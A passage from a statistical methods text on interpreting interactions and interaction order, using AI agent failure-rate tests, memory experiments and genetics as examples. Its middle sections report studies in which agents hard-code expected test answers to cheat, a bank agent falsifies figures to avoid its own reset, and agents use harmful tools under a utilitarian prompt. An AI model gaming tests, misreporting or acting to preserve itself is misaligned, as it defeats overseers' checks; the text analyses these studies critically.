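An interval is more informative than any of these single numbers. With 0.5 added to each count, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.2 to +9.4, which includes additivity. But the interval also depends on the correction. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, found that the prior implied by Firth's method often gives narrower intervals than even highly sceptical priors. A theorem in Rainey's *Technical Appendix* to that paper (2016) explains why the choice matters so much. For very large effects in the direction of the separation,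 the data no longer distinguish one effect size from another, so the posterior distribution follows the prior.

When cells differ greatly in size, a correction can even reverse an effect. In the data Beiser-McGrath uses on pairs of countries, there were 62 wars in 454,814 observations of pairs that were not both nuclear powers, and none in 805 observations of pairs that were. Adding 0.5 to each count makes war appear about 4.5 times as likely between nuclear powers as between other pairs. An AI tester with thousands of baseline runs and a few dozen under a rare condition faces the same risk. Running the same number of tests in every cell prevents this reversal, but not the other problems.

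### Agents that always or never cheat

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether AI agents cheat more after a teammate admits to cheating, and its results hit both a floor and a ceiling. The experiment used 420 teams of three agents, 60 for each of seven models. Each agent had a coding task with five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass them all. A scripted fourth teammate said it had cheated, said it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent. Half the teams were also told that an auditor read their chat.

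Each percentage below comes from 60 agents.

| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

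Ozer and colleagues had planned for separation and used Firth regression, with separate baselines for each model and task. A cheating teammate multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.96 (95% interval 1.08 to 4.46), and an honest one multiplied them by 0.35 (0.17 to 0.60). Firth regression gave every model a finite baseline, but it could not show how teammates affect models that never or always cheat. They note that those models add nothing to the two estimates, which describe only the models whose behaviour changed.

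They also conclude that teammates mattered only for models that had not yet decided what to do. This is a claim about an interaction between model and teammate, and the evidence for it varies by model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents usually wrote the expected answer into their code before the teammate spoke, and none of them read the message, so the experiment never tested their response to it. Gemini agents had written in the answer beforehand in only 3.3% of cases, but nearly all of them went on to cheat, so a ceiling could hide any further effect of a cheating teammate.

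The two Claude models read the message in more than 90% of cases and never cheated. In percentage points, they clearly responded less than DeepSeek, whose cheating rate rose by 20 points. In log-odds, the responses cannot be compared. The cheating teammate multiplied DeepSeek's odds of cheating by about 16. The same multiplier would raise a Claude model's cheating rate from a hypothetical 0.01% to 0.16%, and at that rate, 60 independent agents would show no cheating about 91% of the time. The experiment therefore does not show whether the Claude models are less sensitive to a cheating teammate or equally sensitive with a much lower starting rate.

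Even within DeepSeek, the ceiling affects which teammate seems more influential. The honest teammate changed DeepSeek's cheating rate by 33 percentage points and the cheating teammate changed it by 20, but the cheating teammate changed the odds of cheating more, by a factor of 16 compared with 4.4 for the honest teammate. The factor of 16 is imprecise because only one of the 60 DeepSeek agents with a cheating teammate did not cheat.

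## Removable and non-removable interactions

The file-deletion agent's interaction disappears in log-odds, but some interactions remain on every scale. If a deadline makes an agent delete more files without permission when its input is short but fewer when its input is long, no rescaling of the failure rates can turn the decrease into an increase. In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus used this difference to separate interactions that researchers can safely interpret from those they cannot.

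### Loftus's argument

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, was writing about memory experiments, where the outcome is usually the share of items that people remember. His argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers care about the measured rate only because it reflects some underlying quantity in a theory, such as the quality of the stored information.
2. The rate rises whenever the underlying quantity rises, so an increasing function links the two.
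3. The theory rarely says anything more about that function.
4. A conclusion about the underlying quantity is therefore safe only if it holds for every increasing function.

Loftus's example compares recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two study conditions. Recall is better in condition 1, and it falls over time in both conditions but further in condition 2. These results support the conclusions that condition 1 leaves better information in memory and that information decays with time. They don't establish that people forget faster in condition 2, because that depends on how recall relates to information quality. He drew four increasing functions from information quality to recall, one straight and three with diminishing returns, that all fit the same four recall rates. Forgetting is faster in condition 2 under the straight line and one of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under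 another curve, and slower in condition 2 under the third.

The idea comes from conjoint measurement, a theory that R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. Loudness and memory strength can't be measured as length can, by laying rods end to end. Luce and Tukey showed that the order of the outcomes can be enough to measure such quantities. A scale on which two factors' effects add exists if the ordering across combinations of the factors meets certain conditions; otherwise, none does. Loftus applied this reasoning to everyday experiments.

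### The two-by-two test

With two conditions that are each on or off, the signs of their effects settle the matter. Suppose that the effects add on some strictly increasing scale g. Then condition A has the same effect on that scale whether B is on or off:

g(p11) − g(p01) = g(p10) − g(p00)

Because g is strictly increasing, each side of the equation has the same sign as the matching difference in failure rates. So p11 − p01 and p10 − p00 must both be positive, both negative or both zero. The same holds for B's two effects. If A raises failures with B off and lowers them with B on, no such g exists, so the interaction is non-removable.

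The converse also holds. If both conditions raise failures in every setting, p00 is the lowest rate and p11 the highest. A scale can then assign 0 to p00, a to p10, b to p01 and a + b to p11, where a and b are any positive numbers in the same order as p10 and p01, or equal if those rates are equal. Joining these points with straight lines gives a strictly increasing scale, on which the interaction is (a + b) − a − b + 0 = 0. If a condition lowers failures in both settings, the same construction works after swapping its "on" and "off" labels. If a condition has no effect in either setting, there is no interaction to remove.

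| Both off | A only | B only | Both on | A's effect with B off, on | B's effect with A off, on | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 21.5% | +4, +16.5 | +4, +16.5 | Removable |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 99% | +1, +97 | +1, +97 | Removable |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 35% | +20, −5 | +30, +5 | Non-removable |
| 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | +20, −20 | +30, −10 | Non-removable |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 20% | 0, +19 | 0, +19 | Borderline |

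An interaction is non-removable if even one factor's effect reverses. In the third row, B always raises failures, but A's effect changes sign depending on B. Loftus describes the test in terms of graphs, where a reversal appears as crossing lines. In this row the lines cross only if B is on the horizontal axis, so a tester who plots the results only with A on that axis can miss the reversal.

A reversal in the sign of A's effect also survives if B changes the measurement. Suppose B is the length of the log file and the grader is less accurate on long files, so the link differs between the two settings of B. Each effect of A compares two cells with the same setting of B, so its sign is correct as long as both links are increasing.

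If both conditions affect the failure rate, a finding of no interaction depends on the measurement scale, just as a removable interaction does.

### Three equal cells

In the last row of the table, the agent fails 20% of the time when both conditions are present and 1% of the time otherwise. Condition A therefore has no effect when B is absent and a large effect when B is present. For the effects to add, a scale would have to give 1% and 20% the same value, which no strictly increasing scale does, so rescaling the measured rates cannot remove the interaction.

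Two conditions can interact in the failure rate even when their effects on an underlying quantity are additive. Suppose an agent can read 100,000 tokens and its task takes up 20,000. Condition A adds a log file of 50,000 tokens, and condition B adds a chat history of the same length. The input is then 20,000 tokens with neither condition, 70,000 with either one and 120,000 with both. The agent can no longer see the instruction not to delete files only when the input exceeds its limit, so its failure rate is 1% with neither condition or just one, and 20% with both. The effects on input length add exactly, but the failure rate doesn't show this because it stays at 1% until the input exceeds the limit.

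A tester can undo a strictly increasing link by rescaling the rates, but not a link with a flat stretch, which gives different inputs the same failure rate. Loftus avoided this problem by assuming a strictly increasing link and true probabilities other than 0 and 1. Under those assumptions, his rule counts lines that only touch as crossing, so he would have called this interaction interpretable. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) added to his scheme a class for interactions on the cusp between removable and non-removable.

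The same class includes the reverse pattern, in which either condition alone raises the failure rate from 1% to 20% and both together also give 20%. The two effects may add on an underlying scale while the failure rate levels off at 20%.

Real data can never place an interaction firmly in this class, because no finite number of runs can show that three rates are exactly equal. Tiny differences in the rates also move an interaction out of the class. If each condition alone gives a failure rate of 1.1%, the interaction is removable. If each alone gives 0.9%, the interaction is non-removable, because each condition lowers failures on its own but the two together raise them.

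### How well researchers know the distinction

Wagenmakers and colleagues also used citation histories, statistics textbooks and a questionnaire to examine how widely Loftus's point had spread in 33 years. The supplement, *Accompanying Materials for “On the Interpretation of Uninterpretable Interactions”*, describes how 100 psychology students and faculty members explained their answers to three questions about plotted interactions. Respondents gave 268 explanations out of a possible 300. About half (136) relied on the plotted values or on the interaction's statistical significance. Fewer than one in ten gave the correct reason, that a transformation could remove the interaction. The marking was generous, since any mention of a possible non-linear relation between the theoretical concept and the measure counted as correct.

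### Objections to the test

A tester who looks only at the signs of the effects ignores anything else known about the link. In the second row of the table, the baseline failure rate is 1% and each factor alone gives 2%, so additivity predicts a joint rate of 3% to 4% on the failure-rate, log, log-success and log-odds scales. The observed rate is 99%, yet the interaction is removable, because some increasing curve rises by 1 point over one step and by 97 over the next. Such a curve can exist, as the token limit shows, but a tester needs a reason to believe in it. In the vehicle-search data, both race and sex raised the search rate in every comparison, so that interaction is also removable, even though the rate for Black men was above the prediction of all six links.

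A removable interaction may therefore still be present, but establishing it requires an argument about the link function, because the order of the four rates is not enough by itself.

Loftus allows for arguments based on the shape of the link between the underlying quantity and the measured rate. If the link has diminishing returns, two factors that each raise the rate and have additive effects on the underlying quantity will always raise the rate together by less than the sum of their separate increases. A joint increase above that sum must then come from an interaction in the underlying quantity. Loftus found that S-shaped links don't support this inference, because they bend upwards in one part and downwards in another.

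A tester who knows which part of the curve applies can draw a stronger conclusion. The logistic and probit curves both bend upwards below 50%, so if all four failure rates are in that range, effects that add on the underlying scale must give a joint failure rate above the baseline plus the two separate increases. Suppose an agent fails 1% of the time at baseline, 15% under either condition alone and 20% under both. Adding the two 14-point increases to the baseline gives 29%, so the conditions weaken each other's effects on both the failure-rate scale and the underlying scale, even though the interaction is removable in Loftus's sense.

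The choice of measure can also strengthen the argument. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* warns against interpreting non-crossing interactions in the share of words recalled, because that share is very unlikely to be linearly related to memory. It describes d′, a standard measure of how well people tell old items from new ones, as less prone to this problem.

#### Reversals that come from noise

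Loftus notes that sample averages may show an interpretable interaction when the true averages do not, or the reverse. This happens easily when a condition has a weak effect. Suppose A raises the failure rate from 10% to 12% whether or not B is on. With 200 runs per cell, about a third of tests would show A raising failures at one setting of B and lowering them at the other.

To claim that B reverses the effect of A, a tester needs good evidence of A's effect both with B off and with B on, and the claim is only as strong as the weaker evidence. A significant interaction is not enough. If A raises the failure rate by 30 percentage points with B off and appears to lower it by 1 point with B on, the interaction will be significant in any reasonably large test, but the 1-point drop may be chance.

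#### The smallest of three effects

Garcia-Marques and colleagues (2014) argue in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest effect in a 2×2 analysis of variance is always uninterpretable. Such an analysis has three effects: the main effect of A, the main effect of B and the interaction. A little algebra shows why one of them always depends on the scale. Let MA and MB be the two main effects in percentage points, and let I be half the interaction. Then:

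- A's effect is MA − I with B off and MA + I with B on.
- B's effect is MB − I with A off and MB + I with A on.

A factor's effects have opposite signs exactly when I is larger in size than that factor's main effect (MA for A, MB for B). So the interaction is removable if it is the smallest of the three effects and non-removable if it is larger than at least one main effect. In the file-deletion example, MA and MB are both 10.25 points and I is 6.25, so the interaction is removable.

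The three effects are interchangeable in this argument because relabelling the four cells turns a main effect into the interaction. If a main effect is the smallest of the three, it is the one that a change of scale can remove or reverse. For example, A might raise the failure rate from 1% to 5% with B off and lower it from 60% to 50% with B on. On average, A then lowers failures by 3 percentage points but raises the log-odds of failure by 0.62. When A's effect changes direction with B, as it does here, the interaction is present on every scale, but whether A makes failures more common on average depends on the scale.

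### Does utilitarian framing reverse its effect?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, 2026) report a reversal of this kind in AI agents. They placed agents in 16 scenarios in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance where the rules conflicted with the agent's assigned goal. In one scenario, a bank's agent could either report a breach of a risk threshold, which would trigger its own reset, or falsify the figures. Each agent had three compliant tools and three harmful ones. A run counted as misaligned if it ended with the agent using the final harmful tool.

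In two experiments with the model Qwen3-235B, Wang and colleagues added a prompt telling the agent to maximise overall welfare, even if this meant being flexible about rules. The preliminary experiment used strict feedback, which blocked the harmful tools. The main experiment used moderate feedback, which gave strong warnings but let the tools work.

| Feedback | No ethical framework | Utilitarian prompt | Change |
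|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks harmful tools (preliminary experiment) | 79.7% | 56.8% | −22.9 points |
| Warns but allows them (main experiment) | 70.3% | 98.7% | +28.4 points |

This table shows a non-removable interaction when read as a 2×2 test. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict feedback leads utilitarian reasoning towards compliance, while permissive feedback lets it justify breaking rules.

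But each row comes from a different experiment, and neither experiment tested the utilitarian prompt under both kinds of feedback. Something besides the feedback also seems to have differed between the experiments. Both included runs with no ethical framework under each kind of feedback, and the results of these runs should match. With blocking feedback, however, the misalignment rate was 79.7% in the preliminary experiment and 64.1% in the main one. With warnings, it was 90.8% and 70.3%. A comparison of ten models gives 86.4% for the same model at nominally the same baseline as the 70.3%. These unexplained gaps of 16 to 20 points are nearly as large as the effects of the utilitarian prompt. The prompt's effect differed in sign between the experiments, but the design cannot show that feedback was the reason.

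The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In the preliminary experiment, the utilitarian prompt barely changed the share of runs in which the agent used no harmful tool, from 19.6% to 21.3%. By subtraction, the share of failed attempts, in which the agent used a harmful tool but did not finish with the final one, rose from 0.7% to 21.9%. So the prompt mostly turned completed violations into incomplete ones, perhaps because agents gave up after the system blocked them. If any use of a harmful tool counts as a failure, the failure rate fell by only 1.7 points, from 80.4% to 78.7%, compared with 22.9 points for completed violations. If that small drop is noise, the prompt had no effect in one experiment and a large one in the other, which is the borderline pattern rather than a reversal.

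Counting any harmful tool use as a failure also changes a second reversal that Wang and colleagues report. Lowering the stakes of the scenario reduced misalignment by 11.3 points in the preliminary experiment and raised it by 17.9 in the main one. But the share of preliminary runs with no harmful tool use fell from 19.6% to 8.9%, so by the broader measure, lower stakes raised failures by 10.7 points, the same direction as in the main experiment.

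Changing the definition of failure reclassifies some runs, so it can reverse effects that a change of scale cannot. The conclusion of the two-by-two test holds even when the link function is unknown, but it may not hold under a different definition of failure.

### Do alignment instructions backfire in Japanese?

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, used a design better suited to finding a reversal. Groups of ten agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B, talked through a 15-turn scenario set in a closed facility, where pressure to take part in coercion kept rising. Fukui varied the language and the number of agents instructed to refuse harmful requests and protect others, and ran each combination 15 times. The outcome was an index of "collective pathology", which adds the standardised frequencies of private-monologue markers and sexual keywords and subtracts that of protective keywords.

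| Language | No agents instructed | All agents instructed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +1.27 | −1.22 | −2.49 |
| Japanese | −0.52 | +1.00 | +1.52 |

These four cells form a crossed design within one study. The instructions lowered the index in English and raised it in Japanese, so no increasing transformation of the index could remove the interaction. Each effect compares groups that speak the same language, so the difference in keyword lists between the languages would not alone affect this conclusion.

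The index's weakness is that it is a sum, so whether it rises or falls depends on how much weight each part gets. Standardising divides each part by its standard deviation, which can differ between languages, so the same change in behaviour can raise the index in one language and lower it in another. Suppose the instructions raise monologue by 2 percentage points and protective speech, which the index subtracts, by 10 in both languages. If the standard deviations are 1 and 10 points in Japanese, the index rises by 2/1 − 10/10 = 1. If they are 4 and 5 points in English, it falls by 10/5 − 2/4 = 1.5.

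The weights used in Fukui's first study are unclear, because the paper describes standardising within each combination of condition and language, which would make every average in the table zero. A second study, with 16 languages, shows that the parts behave differently. The instructions raised the index in eight languages and lowered it in the other eight, and only the monologue part differed significantly between these groups. The software detected monologue by looking for text in parentheses or between asterisks. The groups remained distinct under 27 sets of weights, but Fukui had sorted the languages by the direction of their change, which made a difference between the groups likely.

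The evidence for an increase in Japanese is also much weaker than that for a decrease in English. The English change was 1.84 standard deviations (p < 0.001), while the Japanese change was 0.77 (95% interval 0.06 to 1.92, p = 0.038). Fukui had not preregistered this study and did not expect the reversal, so the Japanese result needed replication.

Later studies gave it limited support:

- In the 16-language study, the published averages for Japanese rise by only 0.21. A summary column lists 0.77, but that column does not match the averages beside it. Across the eight languages where the index rose, the trend was not significant, and Fukui describes the overall pattern as an "asymmetric failure" and not a mirror-image reversal.
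- In a third study with Llama, the index rose again in Japanese, by 0.53 standard deviations. With 15 runs per cell, an approximate 95% interval runs from −0.2 to +1.3.
- In a fourth study, the index fell slightly in Japanese for both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B. Neither change was significant, and Fukui concludes that the increase is specific to Llama.

The repeated increases with Llama make a reversal plausible but do not establish one. Even if a reversal were confirmed, Japanese itself might not be the cause. The instructions were in English in every language condition, so the agents speaking Japanese had to apply instructions written in another language. Fukui acknowledges this alternative explanation and notes that none of the studies gave the alignment instructions in Japanese.

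## Interaction order with three or more conditions

With two conditions, the signs of their effects show whether a change of scale can remove the interaction. A third condition can change how the first two interact. For example, an agent with a deadline and a long log file might rarely delete files without permission unless the disk is also nearly full. A tester might then report that the failure needs all three conditions at once. Whether such results contain a three-way interaction depends on the scale. How important the interaction looks also depends on whether the tester measures effects from one baseline cell or averages them over all the cells.

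### Defining interaction order

Three on/off conditions give eight cells, with failure rates from p000 (none on) to p111 (all on). The three-way interaction is the interaction between A and B with C on, minus the same interaction with C off:

three-way interaction = [g(p111) − g(p101) − g(p011) + g(p001)] − [g(p110) − g(p100) − g(p010) + g(p000)]

Splitting the cells by A or by B instead gives the same number. A four-way interaction is the difference between two three-way interactions, and the same step applies for each further condition. An interaction among k conditions is therefore a sum over 2^k cells, where a cell has a plus sign if an even number of the k conditions are off and a minus sign otherwise. Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, define interactions of any size this way, with all other conditions off.

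The interaction order of a set of results is the number of conditions in the largest combination with a nonzero interaction on the chosen scale. Results that are additive on that scale have order one.

High-order interactions are hard to measure because every cell adds sampling error. With 100 runs per cell and failure rates near 50%, each rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error is then 14 points for a three-way interaction and 28 points for a five-way interaction.

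### Three conditions that add in log-odds

Suppose the agent's log-odds of deleting files are −10 at baseline, and the deadline, the log file and the full disk each add 4.

| Conditions on | Log-odds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0.005% |
| Any one | −6 | 0.25% |
| Any two | −2 | 11.9% |
| All three | +2 | 88.1% |

On the failure-rate scale, the interaction between any two conditions is 11.9 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.005 = 11.4 percentage points when the third is off and 88.1 − 11.9 − 11.9 + 0.25 = 64.5 points when it is on. The three-way interaction is the difference, 53 points. A tester who measured each condition alone and each pair would predict a failure rate of 35% with all three on, but would observe 88%.

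In log-odds, the two-way interactions are −2 + 6 + 6 − 10 = 0 with the third condition off and 2 + 2 + 2 − 6 = 0 with it on, so the three-way interaction is also zero. The same eight cells have interaction order three in failure rates and order one in log-odds. In log failure rates, the order is again three, but the three-way interaction is negative (−1.75) because multiplying up from the rates for single conditions and pairs predicts an impossible failure rate of 509%.

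### Measuring from a reference cell or averaging over all cells

The 11.4-point figure is for two conditions with the third off. A tester with no natural baseline may prefer 38 points, the average of 11.4 and 64.5. Geneticists and statisticians usually calculate such averages as Walsh coefficients. They code each condition as +1 when on and −1 when off, multiply each cell's outcome by the codes of the conditions in question, and average over all cells.

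A failure that occurs only when both of two conditions are present gives four cells of 0, 0, 0 and 1. *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024) uses this case to compare the two methods. When effects are measured from the cell with both conditions off, neither condition has an effect alone, and the failure is a pure interaction of size 1. The Walsh coefficients for the overall average, each condition and the interaction are all ¼, so the Walsh method also gives each condition a separate effect, equal in size to the interaction.

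The highest order with a nonzero coefficient is always the same in both methods, because each set of coefficients can be calculated exactly from the other. But the methods can divide the results very differently among the lower orders, and analysts often ignore orders that explain little of the variation between cells. If a failure occurs only when three conditions are all present, the three-way interaction is the only nonzero effect measured from the baseline. With Walsh coefficients, that interaction accounts for 14% of the variance across the eight cells, while single conditions and pairs account for 43% each. In the log-odds example, the 53-point three-way interaction explains only 6% of the variance in failure rates, so an analyst might stop at pairs and report an order of two.

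Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose that any two of three conditions, A, B and C, are enough to cause a failure. When C is off, A and B cause a failure only together, so their interaction is +1. When C is on, either A or B is enough, so their interaction is −1, and the average of the two values is zero.

Measuring from a reference cell suits a tester who wants to know how adding conditions affects a particular deployment. Averaging suits a design with no natural baseline. It also reduces noise. In the example of 100 runs per cell, it cuts the standard error of a two-way interaction from 10 points to 7. But an averaged effect depends on which other conditions the test included. Dupic and colleagues point out that adding or fixing one factor changes all the averaged coefficients, so calling them "reference-free", as is common, is misleading.

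### Thresholds, separate pairs and parity

Additive effects can make a run fail only when all three conditions are present, even though that rule sounds like the opposite of additivity. This happens if each condition adds one unit to a hidden total and the run fails when the total reaches three. With a threshold of two, the run fails when at least two conditions are present, and with a threshold of one, it fails when any condition is present.

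A steep logistic curve closely approximates these rules. If each condition adds β to the log-odds and the baseline is −β(m − ½), the failure rate is below 50% with m − 1 conditions and above 50% with m. With β = 20 and m = 3, the baseline is −50, and the agent fails in 0.005% of runs with two conditions and 99.995% with all three. No test of practical size could distinguish this from a strict conjunction, yet the effects add exactly in log-odds. If the rates are exactly 0% and 100%, no rescaling can recover the hidden total, as with the token limit in the two-condition case, but the conditions' effects on that total may still be additive.

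Conditions of unequal strength produce other failure rules. If A adds 2 units, B and C add 1 each, and the threshold is 3, failure requires A and at least one of B and C.

Some failure rules cannot be expressed as a threshold on a sum of the conditions' effects. Suppose an agent fails when A and B are both present, or when C and D are both present, because each pair triggers a separate fault. No condition lowers the failure rate. But if each condition added a fixed amount to a total, A + B and C + D would both have to reach the threshold, while A + C and B + D would both have to fall short of it. This is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to A + B + C + D, which would have to be at least twice the threshold and also less than twice the threshold.

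Parity is a more extreme case, where a run fails when an odd number of conditions are present. For example, three notes in a prompt might each swap the meanings of the labels "safe" and "unsafe". A model that ignores the notes answers wrongly after one or three swaps, and correctly after none or two. Adding a note therefore raises the failure rate when the prompt already has none or two, but lowers it when the prompt has one, so the failure rate cannot be an increasing function of a sum of the notes' separate effects.

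The table shows how both methods describe these rules for three conditions. Interactions are in units of failure rate, so 1 means 100 percentage points.

| The run fails with | Two-way interaction, third condition off | Three-way interaction | Variance from singles, pairs and all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one condition | −1 | +1 | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| At least two | +1 | −2 | 75%, 0%, 25% |
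| All three | 0 | +1 | 43%, 43%, 14% |
| An odd number | −2 | +4 | 0%, 0%, 100% |

Parity and the three threshold rules all have interaction order three in failure rates, so the order does not distinguish parity from the thresholds, but the variance shares do. Under parity, every single condition and every pair has a 50% failure rate once the tester averages over the remaining conditions, so a study that never crosses all three would find no effect.

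### What the ranking of the cells can prove

A strictly increasing change of scale preserves the ranking of cells by failure rate, so an interaction implied by the ranking alone is present on every such scale. Crona, Gavryushkin and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, worked out which rankings imply an interaction. They studied the fitness of organisms with different combinations of mutations, but the argument also applies to failure rates.

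Two conditions give four cells and 24 possible rankings without ties. Only the 16 rankings in which at least one condition's effect reverses imply an interaction.

For three conditions, the test has three steps:

1. List the eight cells from the highest failure rate to the lowest.
2. Write "e" for each cell with an even number of conditions on and "o" for each cell with an odd number.
3. Read the letters from the start, keeping count. If one letter never falls behind the other, the ranking implies a three-way interaction.

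The test works because the three-way interaction is the total for the "o" cells minus the total for the "e" cells. If the running count of "e" cells is never below that of "o" cells, the first "e" cell ranks above the first "o" cell, the second above the second, and so on, so the "e" total is larger on any increasing scale.

Forty percent of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight cells pass this test. The share for n conditions is 2/(2^(n−1) + 1), so it falls to 22% for four conditions and 12% for five. In the log-odds example, the cell with all three conditions ranks first, followed by the pairs, the singles and the baseline, which gives "oeeeoooe". Each letter is ahead at some point, so the ranking does not establish a three-way interaction. This is correct because the effects add in log-odds.

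A tester rarely knows the full ranking, but four comparisons can be enough to show a three-way interaction. They are enough if the eight cells can be split into four pairs, each with an "e" cell that fails more often than its "o" cell. *The geometry of partial fitness orders and an efficient method for detecting genetic interactions* extends this test to any incomplete ranking and gives a fast algorithm for it.

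Crona and colleagues applied the test to three drug-resistance mutations in HIV. The ranking of average fitness was "eoeeeooo", which implies a three-way interaction. The only swap of neighbouring cells that would undo this conclusion is between the top two, but the evidence for their order was very weak (p = 0.47), so the ranking is little proof of an interaction until someone measures that pair better. The evidence from malaria parasites is more convincing. At each of the three highest doses of a drug, counting down from the top of the ranking always gave at least as many "o" cells as "e" cells, which implies a positive three-way interaction.

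#### Checking for an additive scale

A ranking can rule out additivity without proving a three-way interaction. Only 384 of the 40,320 rankings are ones in which each condition always pushes the failure rate in one direction. A count in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, implies that additive effects can produce only 96 of these.

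The other 288 rankings fail a consistency check, which requires that adding the same conditions to two cells not change which one ranks higher. For example, if A alone causes more failures than B alone, then A with C must cause more than B with C. The rule with two separate pairs fails this check. A and B together cause more failures than A and C, which implies that B is stronger than C, but C and D together cause more failures than B and D, which implies the opposite.

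The same mathematics applies to judgements about which of two events is more likely. In 1951 Bruno de Finetti conjectured that any ranking of events that passes these checks must match some assignment of probabilities. As *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recounts, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a five-element counterexample. For failure rates, passing these checks guarantees an additive scale with up to four conditions but not with five or more.

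A counterexample can start from conditions A to E with strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Several combinations then tie, including A + C + D and B + E, which both come to 8. Tiny changes to the strengths can break the ties so that the first three of these comparisons hold:

- D alone causes more failures than A and C.
- B and C cause more failures than A and D.
- A and E cause more failures than C and D.
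- A, C and D cause more failures than B and E.

With those strengths, the fourth comparison is reversed. Its two cells are neighbours in the ranking, and swapping them leaves every simple check passing, because they share no conditions and together use all five, so no condition is left to add to both. But no additive scale can fit the new ranking. Across the four comparisons, A, C and D each appear twice on the left and twice on the right, and B and E each appear once on each side. An additive scale would therefore give the two sides equal totals, yet every comparison makes the left side larger.

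Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the complete condition, which is that an additive scale exists only if no list of comparisons, however long, balances in this way. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) notes that Dana Scott later restated this condition in terms of linear algebra. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) explains that the lists an analyst has to check grow longer as the number of elements rises, so no fixed set of checks works for every case. For a particular ranking, a computer can check whether an additive scale exists by searching for strengths that satisfy all the comparisons at once. The harder problem for a tester is statistical, because five conditions give 32 cells and a contradiction like this one needs good evidence for all four comparisons.

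### Retesting high-order interactions in genetics

Geneticists have run complete versions of these designs by building and measuring every combination of a set of five or more mutations. Each mutation is an on/off condition, and the outcome is a trait such as growth rate or how strongly a protein binds its target. Geneticists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and by 2017 several groups had reported it among three, four or five mutations at once.

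Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, asked whether the wrong scale had produced these results. They first simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the total, P, through the saturating curve (1 + K)P/(1 + KP), with K = 2. When they analyzed the output on a linear scale, they found apparent interactions up to the fourth order, including one among mutations one, two, four and five, although the simulation contained no interactions.

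Their remedy was to estimate the scale from the data:

1. Calculate each mutation's average effect across all combinations of the others.
2. Add these averages to get an additive prediction for every combination.
3. Plot the measured values against the predictions and fit a smooth increasing curve.
4. Use the curve to convert the measurements to a linear scale, and calculate the interactions there.

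The reasoning is that a nonlinear scale bends all the points along one curve, while interactions between particular mutations scatter points around it. In a simulation with both effects, the recovered coefficients matched the true ones closely with a correction for the nonlinear scale (R² = 0.93) but poorly without it (R² = 0.24).

Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven published data sets, each with five or six sites. Five had nonlinear scales. In three of those, mutations had smaller effects when the trait was already high, and in the other two they had larger effects. Interactions among three or more mutations nevertheless remained in all seven data sets, explaining between 2.2% and 31.0% of the variation, with an average of 12.7%.

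The correction mattered most in a data set on an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Two large pairwise interactions that the original researchers had named as important for the enzyme's evolution shrank to almost nothing, and six of 27 interactions changed sign. The researchers probably introduced the scale themselves. They measured the dose of antibiotic needed to stop growth, ranked the doses, and used the ranks to assign fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. The fitted curve recovered that exponential shape.

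In a data set on proteins binding to DNA, correcting the scale barely changed the pairwise interactions (R² = 0.95 between values before and after) but changed the three-way interactions substantially (R² = 0.43). Higher-order interactions are thus more sensitive to a mistake about the scale.

Sailer and Harms note that researchers had measured and published these sets of mutations because they were interesting, so the 12.7% average is not a general estimate. It also depends on how flexible the fitted curve is. A sufficiently complicated polynomial would account for all the variation as an effect of the scale, leaving none to interactions, so Sailer and Harms recommend the simplest curve that fits well. Their curve could bend in only one direction, so it could not flatten at both ends as a measurement with a floor and a ceiling does. Some of the remaining interactions may reflect that mismatch.

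### The dispute over protein data

In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) used a model in which each amino acid and each interaction adds to a hidden score. A logistic curve, which flattens at both ends, converts the score to a measurement between a lower and an upper limit. They measured each effect as an average over all sequences rather than relative to the natural protein. To test the model, they fitted it to part of each data set and predicted the rest.

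Across 20 data sets, with between 32 and 160,000 possible sequences each, single amino acids explained a median of 91% of the variance. Adding pairs raised the median to 96%, with no data set below 92%, and three-way interactions added a median of 2 percentage points. Without the curve, single amino acids explained a median of only 59%. The most extreme case was CR9114-B, which records how strongly 65,536 variants of an antibody bind to an influenza B protein. In that data set, 99.9% of the variants were at the lower limit, and the curve raised the variance explained by single amino acids from 1% to 97%.

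Park and colleagues conclude that high-order interactions are weak and affect very few sequences. They attribute contrary earlier reports to two mistakes: not fully accounting for the scale, and measuring from a single reference sequence, which lets noise build up as the order rises.

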